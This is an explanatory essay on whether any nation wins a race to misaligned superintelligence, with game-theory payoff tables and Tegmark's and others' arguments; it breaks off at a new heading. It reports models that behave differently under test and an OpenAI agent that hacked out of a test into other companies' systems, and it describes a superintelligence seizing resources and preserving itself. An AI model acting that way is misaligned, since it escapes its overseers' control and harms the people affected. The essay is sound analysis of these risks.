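# The argument that no nation wins a race to unaligned superintelligence

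## The race to superintelligence and the ideas needed to judge it

Several states, chiefly the United States and China, are racing to build superintelligence, which is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. Proponents of the argument that no nation wins a race to unaligned superintelligence say that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so the country that builds it first would lose along with everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" for that reason. Politicians more often describe it as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. The two sides disagree partly about what the technology will do and partly about strategy, since each country's best choice may depend on what its rival does.

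### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Researchers usually place superintelligence one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, perhaps by as much as people exceed frogs or fieldmice. Predictions of when it will arrive are guesswork. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but forecast dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

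An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended. It is misaligned (some writers say "unaligned") if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. The definition includes "cannot correct" because a wrong goal that engineers can spot and fix is an ordinary fault, and the argument about the race concerns faults they can't fix.

Checking for alignment is hard because developers train modern systems on data, partly with the help of other AI systems, rather than programming their behaviour by hand. They then have to judge from tests how a system will behave outside them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. It also warns that failing to find risks in testing does not mean they are low.

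"Loss of control" is a looser phrase, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people who use it often do not say what control is. Some mean any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. Most mean a takeover by a capable and misaligned AI, though people could lose control in other ways. The argument about the race needs only the worst case, called a "catastrophe" here. A catastrophe is the permanent loss of human control to a misaligned superintelligence, up to and including human extinction. An AI agent that escapes its restrictions for a weekend is out of control, but the escape is not a catastrophe in this sense because the loss of control is temporary.

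### Why the first state might dominate the rest

A country has a decisive advantage if its lead is large enough for it to dominate every other state. New weapons seldom give a country such a lead for long, because rivals copy them. Superintelligence might be different because AI can do AI research. Better systems help design still better ones, and this process might accelerate into what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought it at least as likely as not that, within about five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast.

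A short lead matters more as research speeds up. At ten times the present pace, six months of research would yield as much as five years do now. A country that entered the intelligence explosion six months before its rival could therefore be years ahead, measured at today's pace, before the rival's own explosion began. It could also run many copies of its best system at once, so it would have an advantage in the number of its systems as well as their quality.

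The leading country would then have to turn its lead into power over other states, and the main obstacle is nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed country that has fallen behind can still threaten to destroy the leader's cities. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could remove that threat, either by finding the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers for the leader to destroy in a first strike, or by designing a missile defence that stops every warhead.

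Each step has its doubters. New ideas still have to go through procurement and manufacturing, which delays their effects outside the laboratory. Spies might steal the leader's advances before they made much difference. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military step in a collection of papers from RAND, a research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025)). Fearon argues that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender has many cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movement, other means of delivery and computers not connected to any network. On that view, even an enormous lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

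Fearon's objection seems strong against the idea of a clean military victory, but it does less to show that governments will stop pursuing one. In the same collection, Karl Mueller observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to race, or even to attack first.

### Who is racing in late 2026

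Racing here means developing AI mainly to reach superintelligence before a rival, accepting less safety in exchange for speed. Companies do most of the building. The American leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. One of them, DeepSeek, was almost unknown until early 2025, when its sudden success cut the value of American technology shares by a trillion dollars.

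Chinese laboratories are some months behind American ones, though estimates vary with who makes them and what they measure. Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. A Mozilla study that looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put the gap at four months, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months and points to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. All of these estimates compare existing models and do not measure the distance to superintelligence.

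Governments do less of the building, but their officials often talk about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to "race" to AGI. On 13 September 2026 a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, who also ties American prosperity and safety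 to winning and fears that a Chinese lead would mean better Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks.

These statements are about "AI", which covers chips, chatbots and military software, and a government can want to lead in all of those without aiming at superintelligence. The vocabulary became more confusing in September, when the White House said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So when Bessent says "SI", he means AI in general, including systems already on sale.

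Chinese officials use milder language. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for "healthy" competition and spoke of a shared responsibility to manage AI for good, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*. But that same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. It is disputed whether China is racing to superintelligence; Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two governments have since opened a dialogue on testing models and warning each other of serious incidents, but neither has promised to slow down.

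### A payoff table for two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers a simple way to lay out the problem. Suppose that two countries, A and B, each decide once whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's decision. Pausing means stopping work towards superintelligence but carrying on with ordinary AI. The numbers below, called payoffs, represent how good each outcome is for each country, counting everything its government cares about. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

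| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that races while its rival pauses gains a decisive advantage, worth 4, and the rival gets 0. If both pause, they keep roughly the world they have, worth 3 to each. If both race, neither pulls clearly ahead, and both bear the expense and danger of the race for a payoff of 1 each.

In such a table, a country's best reply is the choice that gives it the higher payoff, given what the other country does. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best reply in both cases, so it strictly dominates pausing, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. A gains exactly 1 by racing in either case, so its best choice doesn't depend on how much it trusts B. The same reasoning holds for B.

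Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual pausing is not stable, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other pauses. This pattern of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not solve it, and a promise to pause is unreliable unless the country that breaks it is punished.

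Dominance can also be weak, meaning that one choice is never worse than the other and sometimes better. Suppose Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed country stays safe even after falling far behind, so that pausing while the rival races is no worse than a tied race. The two 0s in the table then become 1s. Racing still beats pausing by 4 to 3 if the rival pauses, but both choices score 1 if the rival races. Racing now only weakly dominates pausing, and the case for it is somewhat weaker, because a government that was sure its rival would race would gain nothing by racing too.

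We can also change a different payoff in the original table, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4 to the country that does it. The payoff might be lower because spies would erode the lead, or because a frightened rival might attack before the work was finished.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A should still race, since 1 is better than 0. But if B pauses, A now does better to pause too, since 3 is better than 2. Neither choice dominates the other, and the table has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries pause and one in which both race. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. Each country wants to pause if the other will, but may race because it doubts that the other will pause.

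How confident A must be that B will pause depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will pause. Pausing gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If racing while B pauses were worth only 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to one third. Changing a payoff can therefore change how sure each side must be before it pauses, even if the type of game stays the same.

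It is hard to tell from public statements which game the players think they are in. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company, said they supported a coordinated slowdown. People in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma would say that, because in both games the players prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ only once the other side has stopped, when a player in a trust dilemma keeps its word and a player in a prisoner's dilemma is tempted to break it. Trump's public description fits neither game. In a Russian news agency's account, ПРАЙМ's *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026), he called the race one with only a winner and a loser. Taken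 literally, that leaves no outcome that both countries would prefer to racing, and so nothing for them to negotiate about.

The tables do not account for governments' ability to watch each other and change course, or for their limited control over the companies that build the systems. More importantly, they leave out the possibility of catastrophe. Every number so far is based on the assumption that a country which builds superintelligence stays in charge of it, and those who claim that nobody wins the race reject that assumption. How much, if at all, does the risk of misalignment change the table?

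## The claim that the winner loses too

Tegmark argues that if the winner loses too, every outcome in which somebody races changes. He makes the case most fully in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which distinguishes an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, where both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He puts that line at AGI rather than superintelligence because he expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion.

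This definition turns the first payoff table into a different game. Suppose that every country that races builds superintelligence, that the superintelligence is always misaligned, and that catastrophe is worth −10 to each country.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −10, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and −10 by racing. If B races, A gets −10 whatever it does. Pausing therefore weakly dominates racing. A can't win a prize by racing and has no reason to fear that B will.

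Tegmark sums this up with a line from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because a country that stays out still loses if its rival finishes. Neither country can save itself by stopping alone, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. One reader of the essay replied that the winning move is instead agreement.

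### Tegmark's wording since 2023

The phrase "suicide race" goes back at least to the spring of 2023. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that was then calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In Fridman's podcast *Max Tegmark* (2023), released on 13 April, he said that rapidly building systems that aren't fully safe "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race", according to a *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Twelve days later TIME published Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), which likens superintelligence to an approaching asteroid that people refuse to look at. One of the excuses he mocked was that a pause would help China, and he wrote that the contest was "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'".

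Tegmark's later statements drop the "probably". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that an "entente" of democracies reach powerful AI first. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Tegmark replied that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners. A month later he told an audience in Lisbon that whoever got AGI first would lose control of it and "ruin it for everyone", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. About a week after that, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he was responding to the congressional commission that wanted a national programme to build AGI. He called an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence the "almost inevitable result" of such a race, and accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable.

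Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025) quotes him telling an interviewer in June 2025 that researchers were much closer to working out how to build such systems than how to control them. In response to Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, he said on 30 July 2026 that it was "pretty obvious" that whoever built superintelligence first would lose and take the rest of the world with them, according to the transcript of Democracy Now!'s broadcast *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

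Tegmark was on the programme to discuss an OpenAI agent that had hacked its way out of a test and into several other companies' computers. He called the episode a canary in the coal mine, but accepted that it had done no enormous harm. It shows that a current system can break out of an enclosure its makers thought secure. That gives some reason to doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

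*The Hopium Wars* gives no probability of catastrophe, only phrases such as "overwhelmingly likely". The confidence therefore has to come from the reasons.

### The argument in steps

Tegmark doesn't number his premises, but his statements amount to roughly this:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align it.
2. Nobody, including its builder, can control a misaligned superintelligence.
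3. The harm it does ignores borders.
4. Racing makes both sides cut corners on safety.
5. For every government, catastrophe is worse than losing to its rival.
6. So no racer gains by finishing first.

The premise about timing is a judgement of probability. The premises about control, borders and cutting corners are factual claims, although nobody can directly test the ones about control and borders without building a superintelligence. The comparison between catastrophe and defeat is a value judgement, which Tegmark seldom states as a premise, perhaps because he finds it obvious.

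He argues that building a mind is easier than understanding one. He expects engineers to build thinking machines before they understand how to give them goals, just as they made flying machines long before anyone could make a mechanical bird. He says that most of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model combined with long-term memory, code and other tools, and he regards research on aligning hybrids as extremely primitive. These are good reasons to think that the problem was far from solved in 2024, but they are weaker evidence about how long solving it will take. Noosphere89, a pseudonymous reader who wrote the longest reply to the essay, pointed out that only one method of alignment has to work.

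The premise about control is partly true by definition, since "misaligned" already means that the makers cannot correct the system's goals. The further claim is that the system would be powerful enough to get its way. In the TIME essay, Tegmark argues that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, even if it hated no one, because both would help it achieve the goal. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were smarter than rhinos and wanted their habitat and horns. The comparison illustrates the gap in power well, but it is a weaker guide to what goals the machine would have, because engineers will at least be trying to make a superintelligence serve people, whereas nobody designed humans to serve rhinos.

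Fewer people dispute that a catastrophe would cross borders. In an interview with Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, Tegmark asked, "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American". In *Who’ll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman, who thinks that being first in AI will matter only in some areas, also regards the risk of systems going rogue as a shared problem. But the premise holds only for very large failures. A weaker system that went wrong might well do most of its damage in the country that built it, and a rival could then benefit.

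As evidence that competition leads to haste, Tegmark listed four precautions that he said people once thought sensible for powerful AI: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't let outsiders build on it, and don't start an arms race. By April 2023 the industry had ignored all four. He thought the heads of the companies meant well but could not resist commercial and geopolitical pressure.

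But a government that believed the rest of the argument would have every reason to be careful, because it would share in the ruin. It would cut corners only if it doubted the danger or thought its rival would build something even worse. Tegmark more or less accepts this. In a reply to another reader, he wrote that American and Chinese leaders still had not understood the payoffs, and he blamed a disinformation campaign like the tobacco industry's. On this account the racers have made a mistake, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma reach the bad outcome even when they understand the game perfectly. His view of pausing shifted in the same way. In 2023 he wrote that "no player can pause alone", but by late 2024 he expected each government to impose safety standards on its own companies for selfish reasons.

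As for the value judgement, the TIME essay ridicules the idea that losing control to "Chinese minds" could be scarier than losing it to alien digital minds that care nothing for people. A few people would welcome the machines, and Tegmark mentions the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has asked why the smartest should not become powerful. More commonly, people object because they fear a permanent dictatorship more than extinction. Noosphere89 thought this comparison was a crucial point of disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei.

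Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is a little too strong. The premise on timing contains the word "probably", so the conclusion should be that racers will probably not gain. A government might accept that and still race if the prize were large enough or if it felt sure its rival would go ahead regardless.

### Other versions of the argument

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, reached a similar position earlier and states it more cautiously. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she addressed people who feared that someone would build a machine capable of annihilating humanity. She urged them to consider trying to stop anyone from building such machines, a more basic response than building a safer one first.

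Grace's 2023 article in TIME explicitly compares AI development to a classic arms race, which one side could always in theory win by getting ahead. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", which can make rushing the losing move. Grace writes "may" and "can" because she thinks whether rushing is a mistake depends on quantities that people seldom estimate, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everybody, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond when one side speeds up. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint, reasoning that he can at least sprint more carefully than someone else would.

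Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI as a Trojan horse race*, because people kept telling her that AI must be a race since so many companies were plainly racing. She answers that behaviour doesn't reveal incentives. For example, chess champions could play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes were for draughts. In her new analogy, several cities each try to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this doesn't give a city a reason to want the biggest horse. A later forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, credits Grace and disputes the same assumption, that each side is better off building AI regardless of what the other does.

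Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, makes the broader claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI itself is the "inevitable winner" of the present race. Companies and governments race because they think intelligence will give them power, but he argues that AGI will absorb power instead of granting it. Part of his reasoning does not depend on misalignment. In a later chapter, he asks what happens to war when generals have to keep deferring to AI, or put it in charge, because hesitation would give the enemy a decisive advantage. Even generals with perfectly obedient systems could end up making no decisions themselves.

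Aguirre also counts dangers that could arrive before anyone builds superintelligence. A rival that feared a decisive advantage might start a war to prevent it, and systems that follow orders faithfully could help many more people make weapons of mass destruction. Solving alignment would not remove these dangers. Including them makes Aguirre's case harder to answer with a technical breakthrough, but also less precise. A country whose leaders keep control and dominate the world with obedient machines has won in the ordinary sense, even if most of its citizens are much worse off.

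Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) state the claim most flatly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They confine it to systems built with something like present methods and understanding, but within that limit they hold that the builder's identity and intentions make no difference. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) likewise gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI would be an unprecedented catastrophe if it came this decade. Soares explained the mechanism on the podcast Clearer Thinking: if machines don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The argument doesn't depend on a race, since it would apply equally to a single company with no competitors.

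### Is the danger in the technology or in the haste?

These versions mix two claims that have different consequences. The technology claim is that a superintelligence would be misaligned no matter who built it or how carefully, given what people now know or are likely to learn soon. The haste claim is that racing causes the misalignment by leaving too little time for safety.

Suppose that a superintelligence built in a two-year dash has a 90% chance of being misaligned. If ten years of careful work would reduce that to 2%, most of the danger comes from haste. If the same ten years would reduce it only to 85%, most of the danger comes from the technology, and a careful builder would face almost as much risk as a hasty one. The risk of the two-year dash is the same in both cases, so evidence that racing is dangerous doesn't show which case is true. That depends on how quickly alignment research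 would progress if people had more time.

The haste claim allows that a country could still win by going slowly. If it ended up with an aligned superintelligence, it could have both safety and a decisive advantage. In Grace's thin ice analogy, the careful walkers do reach the far shore. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that also allows for slow success. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies in several countries would scale up safely towards superintelligence, taking perhaps a decade over changes that might otherwise come in a single year.

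A government could use the haste claim to justify extending its lead. If safety takes time, a country two years ahead of its rival can spend one year on testing and still finish first. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked whether the leader needs "room to manoeuvre" to develop AGI safely. On this reasoning, the danger is greatest in a close race, where neither side has time to spare for testing. A government may therefore conclude that it should slow its rival down instead of itself.

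If the technology claim is true, a lead is worth nothing, because the leader has no use for the extra time. A careful laboratory in California would cause the same catastrophe as a careless one in Shenzhen. The only safe course would be for nobody to build superintelligence until the science has changed, which could take decades. This is a much stronger claim, so it needs much stronger evidence.

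Tegmark uses both. In his attack on the proposed Manhattan Project, he says that a competitive race will leave "no opportunity" to solve the problems of control and alignment. In the next sentence he calls the resulting intelligence "inherently uncontrollable". If it is, having more opportunity to solve those problems would make no difference. Aguirre also calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable", but allows that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding to do so safely.

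The two claims fit together if "inherently" is read loosely. On that reading, nobody can control such a system with today's methods, and a race would produce one before better methods arrived. This is probably what Tegmark means. *The Hopium Wars* ends by saying that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, which would make little sense if he thought it impossible. A year later he divided the AI safety community into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who don't want to race at all, in a post that *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* reproduces. He put himself in the second group, but wrote that it remained controversial whether a superintelligence could ever meet proper safety standards. So although his slogans rule out any winner, his considered position seems to leave room for one that proceeds slowly and safely and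 succeeds at some distant date.

### The challenge to publish a plan

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark dares anyone who disagrees with him to cite or publish an actual plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. He adds that a company which claims to have a secret plan must be lying, because a company with a real plan would want its competitors to have it too. If a competitor won the race, the company would much rather have that competitor's AGI under control than see unaligned machines take over the Earth.

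That inference is too quick, because an honest company could keep quiet to avoid speeding up the race. In a reply to the essay, a researcher who said they worked full-time on the problem had held back from promoting their ideas for this reason. Explaining how to align an AI agent in enough detail also means explaining how to build one, so publishing might have sped up the race.

Several readers answered the challenge. Noosphere89 proposed creating large sets of artificial examples that display human values, then training the system on them before it became capable enough to fool the people judging it. Another reader pointed to published outlines, including *The Checklist* and *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. The full-time researcher's plan had two main parts. Engineers would make the system consider the consequences before any major action and check them against its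 goals and a written set of ethical principles. They would also keep reminding the underlying language model of its current task and its role as a cautious assistant. A system that reliably followed instructions at around human level could then help align its more capable successors.

Tegmark answered only Noosphere89's plan in any detail. He objected that it contained no theorems, proofs or quantitative limits on risk. He argued that regulators require figures from much less dangerous industries, and put the permitted chance of a reactor meltdown below 0.0001% a year. Noosphere89 thought formal proof was unnecessary and probably out of reach, and preferred to layer several imperfect safeguards. They were open to a rule requiring developers to estimate the chance of their AI ending the world at less than 1%, a threshold 10,000 times Tegmark's yearly figure for reactors.

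The full-time researcher's reply was better because it conceded more. They agreed that a plan is only the start of a safety case, and that a sane world would ban the launch of such systems until people had analysed and tested the methods in closed environments. But they wrote that if the methods might work, "it's not clearly a suicide race". This seems right. Tegmark's demand for guarantees is a reasonable standard for a regulator deciding whether to license a product, because the developer has to show that the product is safe. But his claim that the winner loses is a prediction, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that it's true. A system that nobody can prove safe might have a 5% or a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the difference would matter to a government deciding whether to race.

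Another reply concerned people who accept that the danger is great but expect to build AGI in a sealed laboratory, study it there, and release it only once they feel sure of controlling it. They would still want to have it before their enemies did, if only to learn how dangerous it is. The reader who made this point thought that warnings could make such people race harder, unless they were also convinced that the system would escape from the laboratory. OpenAI's agent, which escaped from its test in July 2026, gives them some reason to believe that it would.

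## How the best choice changes with the probability of misalignment

Tegmark's table treats catastrophe as certain, which few governments do. Under that assumption, pausing is weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than racing, whatever the rival does, and is sometimes better. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 50% has to weigh the prize and the danger by how likely each is, and its best choice may depend on what it expects its rival to do. If the probability of catastrophe is low enough, racing is the dominant choice.

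### A table that includes catastrophe

Let *q* be a decision-maker's credence, meaning their own judgement of the probability, that a superintelligence built in a race causes catastrophe. Two governments can have different values of *q*, but suppose for now that they agree, and that *q* is the same whichever country builds the system.

If the system stays under control, the country that built it wins, which is worth 1, and the other country loses, which is worth 0. Catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and a mutual pause is worth 0.6 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Many people would call −1 far too mild for catastrophe, since it makes the gap between losing and catastrophe no larger than the gap between winning and losing.

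Each payoff is now an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When *q* = 0.1 and A races alone, it has a 90% chance of a safe win and a 10% chance of catastrophe, so its average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is still 10%, but A wins only half of the remaining 90%, so its average is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. If A pauses while B races, A can't win but still shares in any catastrophe, so its average is −0.1. The table gives A's payoffs at three values of *q*, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

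| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A races, B pauses** | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 |
| **Both pause** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Both race** | 0.35 | 0.05 | −1 |
| **A pauses, B races** | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1 |

At *q* = 0.1, racing strictly dominates pausing. It gives A 0.8 instead of 0.6 if B pauses, and 0.35 instead of −0.1 if B races. Both countries would still rather have the 0.6 from a mutual pause than the 0.35 from a mutual race, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, neither country would want to pause because of a one-in-ten chance of losing control forever, even if it knew the other had paused.

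At *q* = 0.3, A does better to pause if B pauses (0.6 against 0.4) and to race if B races (0.05 against −0.3). This is a trust dilemma. The greater danger has made a mutual pause stable, but mutual racing is still stable.

At *q* = 1, A gets 0.6 from a mutual pause and −1 from every other outcome. This is Tegmark's table on a different scale, and pausing is again only weakly dominant.

### When pausing is the best reply to a pause

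The change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma happens at a particular value of *q*, and it takes one line of algebra to find it. Call the value of a mutual pause *m* and the cost of catastrophe *C*, so that catastrophe is worth −*C*. Against a rival that has paused, a racer gets 1 with probability 1 − *q* and −*C* with probability *q*. The average is (1 − *q*) − *qC*, or 1 − *q*(1 + *C*). Pausing gives *m* for certain. A should therefore pause if

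*m* > 1 − *q*(1 + *C*), which is the same as *q* > (1 − *m*) / (1 + *C*).

With *m* = 0.6 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 0.4 / 2, or 20%. The threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse, to 10% if *C* is 3, 4% if *C* is 9, and 1% if *C* is 39. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely can therefore still prefer a mutual pause to racing alone, if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough.

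The choice also depends on the value of the pause. A government that expected a mutual pause to be nearly as good as victory (*m* = 0.9) would pause at any *q* above 5%, even with *C* at 1. One that expected years of stagnation under a pause (*m* = 0.2) would keep racing until *q* passed 40%. Two officials who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to race because one expects less from a pause.

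The formula doesn't include the odds of winning a two-way race or the payoff from losing one. A rival that has paused cannot win, so fear of its victory should not affect the decision to keep pausing alongside it. A senator who is terrified of Chinese supremacy and one who is only mildly worried should have the same threshold, as long as they agree on the payoffs from victory, catastrophe and the mutual pause. Their fears do matter if they doubt that China has paused.

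If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, racing and pausing can't be compared when there is any chance that the rival will race. Both choices then carry some chance of catastrophe, so both have an average of minus infinity. A very large finite *C* avoids this problem. Infinite badness works if the rival has certainly paused, since any risk from racing is then too much. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about decision theory, describes the same trouble in Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. Having a beer also carries some tiny chance of leading to belief, so the infinite reward makes it as good a strategy as going to church. The post takes this objection from the work of the philosopher Alan Hájek.

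### When the rival is certain to finish

Suppose that B will race whatever A does. If A pauses, it gets 0 with probability 1 − *q* and −*C* with probability *q*. If A races, the probability of catastrophe is still *q*, because somebody builds a superintelligence either way and the risk is the same whoever builds it. Both expected payoffs therefore include −*qC*, which cancels out when A compares them.

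What remains is the case in which the system stays under control. There, racing gives A some chance of winning instead of losing. Let *p* be A's chance of finishing first and *W* the gap in value between winning safely and losing safely. Racing then beats pausing by

(1 − *q*)*pW*.

In the table, *p* is one half and *W* is 1. The advantage of racing is 0.45 at *q* = 0.1 and 0.35 at *q* = 0.3. It falls to 0.05 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.005 at *q* = 0.99, and reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain. A government that was 90% sure the race would end in disaster would still do slightly better by joining it, if it was also sure that its rival could not be stopped.

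The severity of the catastrophe does not appear in this formula. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse gives A no extra reason to pause, because A's pause does nothing to prevent it. A vivid account of the danger may well persuade a country that the race is a tragedy without giving it any more reason to stop alone.

In a dialogue in Grace's 2022 essay, her friends make a version of this argument. They grant that racing will probably lead to death, but argue that if the other side will build powerful AI anyway, all that matters is who controls it in the few worlds where people survive. Grace replies that safety work would help whoever finishes first, and that foreigners with a vast intelligence to use might build about as good a future as anyone else. Her first reply disputes the assumption that A cannot change *q*, and her second implies a smaller *W*. If she is right about both,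 the advantage of racing could be tiny or even negative, but neither reply contradicts the algebra.

Assuming that *q* is the same for every builder can also make the case for racing look weaker than it would to a government that trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose A thinks that B's system has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe but that its own, more careful system has only a 30% chance. With the other numbers unchanged, A gets −0.5 by pausing while B races and −0.05 by racing, so racing is better by 0.45. If both systems had a 50% chance, the difference would be only 0.25. Each country may believe that it is the careful one. The assumption could also make the case for racing look too strong, since a pause by A might give B time to be more careful and so lower the risk.

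The table also leaves out the expense of building superintelligence. Suppose that joining the race lowers a nation's payoff by 0.05. If B is certain to race, A then does better by racing only if (1 − *q*) × 0.5 is more than 0.05, which means *q* is below 90%. Above 90%, pausing is better for A whatever B does, so it strictly dominates racing.

Grace's games show the effect of such a loss. In her arms race, each builder loses 1, and a country that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In her suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and each builder loses another 1. She then combines the two games, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. On average, building alone is worth −1, both building is worth −6 each, and holding back while the other builds is worth −10. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does.

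In Grace's game, building strictly dominates when the probability of misalignment is below 45%. Between 45% and 90% the players are in a trust dilemma, and above 90% not building strictly dominates. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and notes that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the research costs of building powerful AI. A more realistic ratio would push the upper boundary very close to 100%, because the cost of building would be trivial compared with the gap between winning and losing. In a model where one side's pause leaves the danger unchanged, pausing therefore strictly dominates only if catastrophe is nearly certain or the prize is hardly worth the cost of competing for it.

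### Why dominance reasoning can mislead

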